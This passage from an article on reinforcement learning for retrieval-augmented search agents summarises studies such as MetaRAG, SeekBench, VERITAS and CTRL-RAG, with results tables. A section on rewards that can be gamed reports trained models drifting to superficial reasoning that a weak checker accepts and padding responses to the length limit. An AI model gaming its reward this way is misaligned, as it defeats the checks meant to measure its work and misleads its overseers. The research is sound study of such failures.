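| Right answer and citations | 83.9 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Use of passages | 83.8 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 89.5 |
| Use of passages × right answer | 85.0 | 89.4 | 84.9 | 88.9 |

The combined reward beat the right-answer reward by 1.4 and 1.8 points on average, and by about 3 points on PRGB. When Tan and colleagues added the two parts instead of multiplying them, the score was higher on PRGB (80.0% against 79.3%) but lower on the other question sets (82.7% against 83.7%). This fits the *Psycho* example, where adding rewards fidelity even when the answer is wrong.

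### MetaRAG: acting on the model's own belief

A search agent also has to decide when it has read enough. SuffiCE, described earlier, trains a model to estimate its chance of success, while MetaRAG trains the agent to act in line with the belief it already has. Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, obtain that belief by asking the model, at each step of training, whether it can answer the question confidently. The belief score is

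b = p(Yes) − p(No)

A decision is consistent if the model answers when b is positive or searches when b is negative. The reward for a run is

correct × (1 + 0.1 × share of decisions that are consistent)

A right answer with three consistent decisions out of four scores 1.075, and a wrong answer scores 0. Before each decision, the system also randomly proposes either searching or answering, and the model must assess the proposal before choosing its own action.

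The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested them on seven question sets. The baselines were Search-R1, which rewards only right answers; HiPRAG, which adds an outside model's judgement of each search; and GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps without a judge.

| Method | 3B, accuracy | 3B, searches | 7B, accuracy | 7B, searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
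| Search-R1 | 33.6% | 2.45 | 39.6% | 2.61 |
| HiPRAG | 36.6% | 1.75 | 42.9% | 2.17 |
| GiGPO | 39.8% | 1.32 | 43.9% | 1.25 |
| MetaRAG | 41.7% | 1.60 | 45.4% | 1.74 |

The belief reward mainly reduces the number of searches. Removing it raised the smaller model's accuracy slightly, to 41.9%, but also raised searches per question from 1.60 to 2.14. Removing the step that assesses a proposed action lowered accuracy to 40.4%. Rewarding consistency even when the final answer was wrong lowered accuracy to 39.6%, which supports giving the consistency bonus only when the answer is right.

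However, a model's belief that it is ready to answer can come from memory rather than evidence, and MetaRAG doesn't check whether the passages agree. Qi and colleagues note that they don't directly train the reasoning to be faithful.

### What reinforcement learning changes in search agents

In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) present SeekBench, a benchmark of how search agents use evidence. They analysed 28,493 runs on seven question sets and compared Qwen2.5-7B with four agents trained by reinforcement learning, including Search-R1. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the evidence at each step, and they counted evidence as good if it was both clear and sufficient.

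The trained agents answered less often than the untrained model at every level of evidence. When they answered with good evidence, they were right 31.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% when they had no supporting evidence.

| Measure | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence: answered without ever having good evidence | 63.1% | 51.1% | 35.3% |
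| Overcaution: had good evidence but never answered | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| Overall error in deciding when to answer | 0.329 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Better judgement may not explain all of the large fall in overconfidence, because an agent that finds good evidence more often has fewer chances to answer without it. The overall error, which compares the agent's behaviour with a rule of answering only when it has good evidence, fell by just 0.020.

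Training seems to have improved the final step less. Even with good evidence, the trained agents got more than two-thirds of their answers wrong. The test may exaggerate this error rate, because the researchers removed questions that agents could answer without searching. But the trained agents' reasoning was also less grounded in the retrieved text, which supported 27% of the untrained model's reasoning steps when its prompt included examples, and a smaller share of every trained agent's.

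### Rewards that a model can game

A model learns whatever raises its reward, including ways to satisfy a checker without reasoning better. Lin and colleagues found that a checker with 1.5 billion parameters caught 40% of the contradictions that a much larger model found, while one with 7 billion caught 94%. When they used the smaller checker in training, the model being trained drifted towards simple, superficial reasoning that the checker could easily parse. The same thing happened with the 7-billion-parameter checker if they skipped the first stage of training.

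CTRL-RAG had a similar problem with length. Without the division by √T, the model learned to write long, repetitive responses until it reached the output limit. Dividing by T stopped responses from growing at all, so CTRL-RAG uses √T as a compromise.

Zhou and colleagues delayed the evidence reward to avoid this kind of gaming. Their method, VERITAS, adds a small reward to Search-R1 when a judging model rates the reasoning as using the retrieved text properly. They rewarded only right answers for the first pass through the data, then phased in the new reward.

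| Training | Accuracy | Proper use of retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Evidence reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Evidence reward phased in | 44.7% | 69.7% |

They interpret the middle row as a sign of gaming, since the evidence score is the highest but accuracy is lower than with the delay. They may be right, but the agent could also have become more faithful without becoming more accurate. We can't tell which happened from these figures because the same judge supplied both the reward and the score. One of the researchers had checked the judge on 100 examples and agreed with it on 91, but those examples came from Search-R1, which hadn't been trained against the judge. A fairer test would use people or a different judge to score the trained agent.

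The training data can also contain shortcuts. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for answering when the passages were sufficient and abstaining when they weren't. In two of their three datasets, the sufficient examples came from one kind of question and the insufficient examples from another. In the third, every question appeared with both a sufficient and an insufficient context. The table shows the error rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

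| Training data | Multi-hop, wrongly answered | Multi-hop, wrongly abstained | Single-hop, wrongly answered | Single-hop, wrongly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-hop | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Sufficient single-hop, insufficient multi-hop | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both versions of every question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

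When trained on the mismatched data, the model apparently learned to rely much more on the kind of question than on whether the evidence was there. Pairing removes that shortcut because the question is the same in both cases, so only the context determines the correct response.

### When the passages are false

Some training data is designed to teach models to follow false passages. *Faithfulness-QA*, by Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), contains 99,094 examples with swapped names, much like those in NQ-Swap, so a model can match the reference answer only by following the passage over its memory. Making the reward depend on a right answer does not stop the model from learning to repeat false claims, because the reference answer is also false.

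Preference training can use similar conflicts. It takes two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In *SFAD* (2026), a model trained only to imitate good responses still relied heavily on memory in 200 test conflicts, while preference training shifted it towards the supplied text. Whether that shift helps depends on the documents, as with the source policies discussed earlier.

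Training can make a model more likely to follow false passages even when the training data contains none. Zhang and colleagues trained four models on the paired data and tested them on questions with either a true passage or an altered one. The table shows how often the models gave the answer stated in the passage.

| Model | True passage, before | True passage, after | False passage, before | False passage, after |
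|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 85.8% | 29.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 85.7% | 18.2% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.6% | 81.3% | 36.9% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 76.6% | 79.4% | 40.2% | 41.7% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, training made little difference when the passage was true, but raised the rate of false answers by 17 points when it was false. This is an improvement on the benchmark, because the prompt instructed the models to answer only from the passage, but it is worse for someone who wants the truth.

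The trade-off may start as early as initial training. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model that learned to use search results at that stage. It was worse than an ordinary model at answering from memory but better at giving the answer its passages supported, especially when those passages were false.

CTRL-RAG doesn't solve this problem either. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can penalise a model for correctly contradicting a false passage, and they leave a fix to future work. One possible fix is to include false passages in training, keep the true answer as the reference, and switch off the reward for using passages on those examples. The model would still need some way to tell true passages from false ones, or it might learn to trust all passages less.

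Another approach lets the user choose whether the model follows the supplied text. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a decoding method with two modes. One tries to recover the answer the model learned in training when the text is misleading, and the other follows the text at the user's request. In tests, the first mode improved accuracy on misleading passages, and the second still followed the text. The method can only recover facts the model has learned, so it doesn't help when a false passage concerns anything else.
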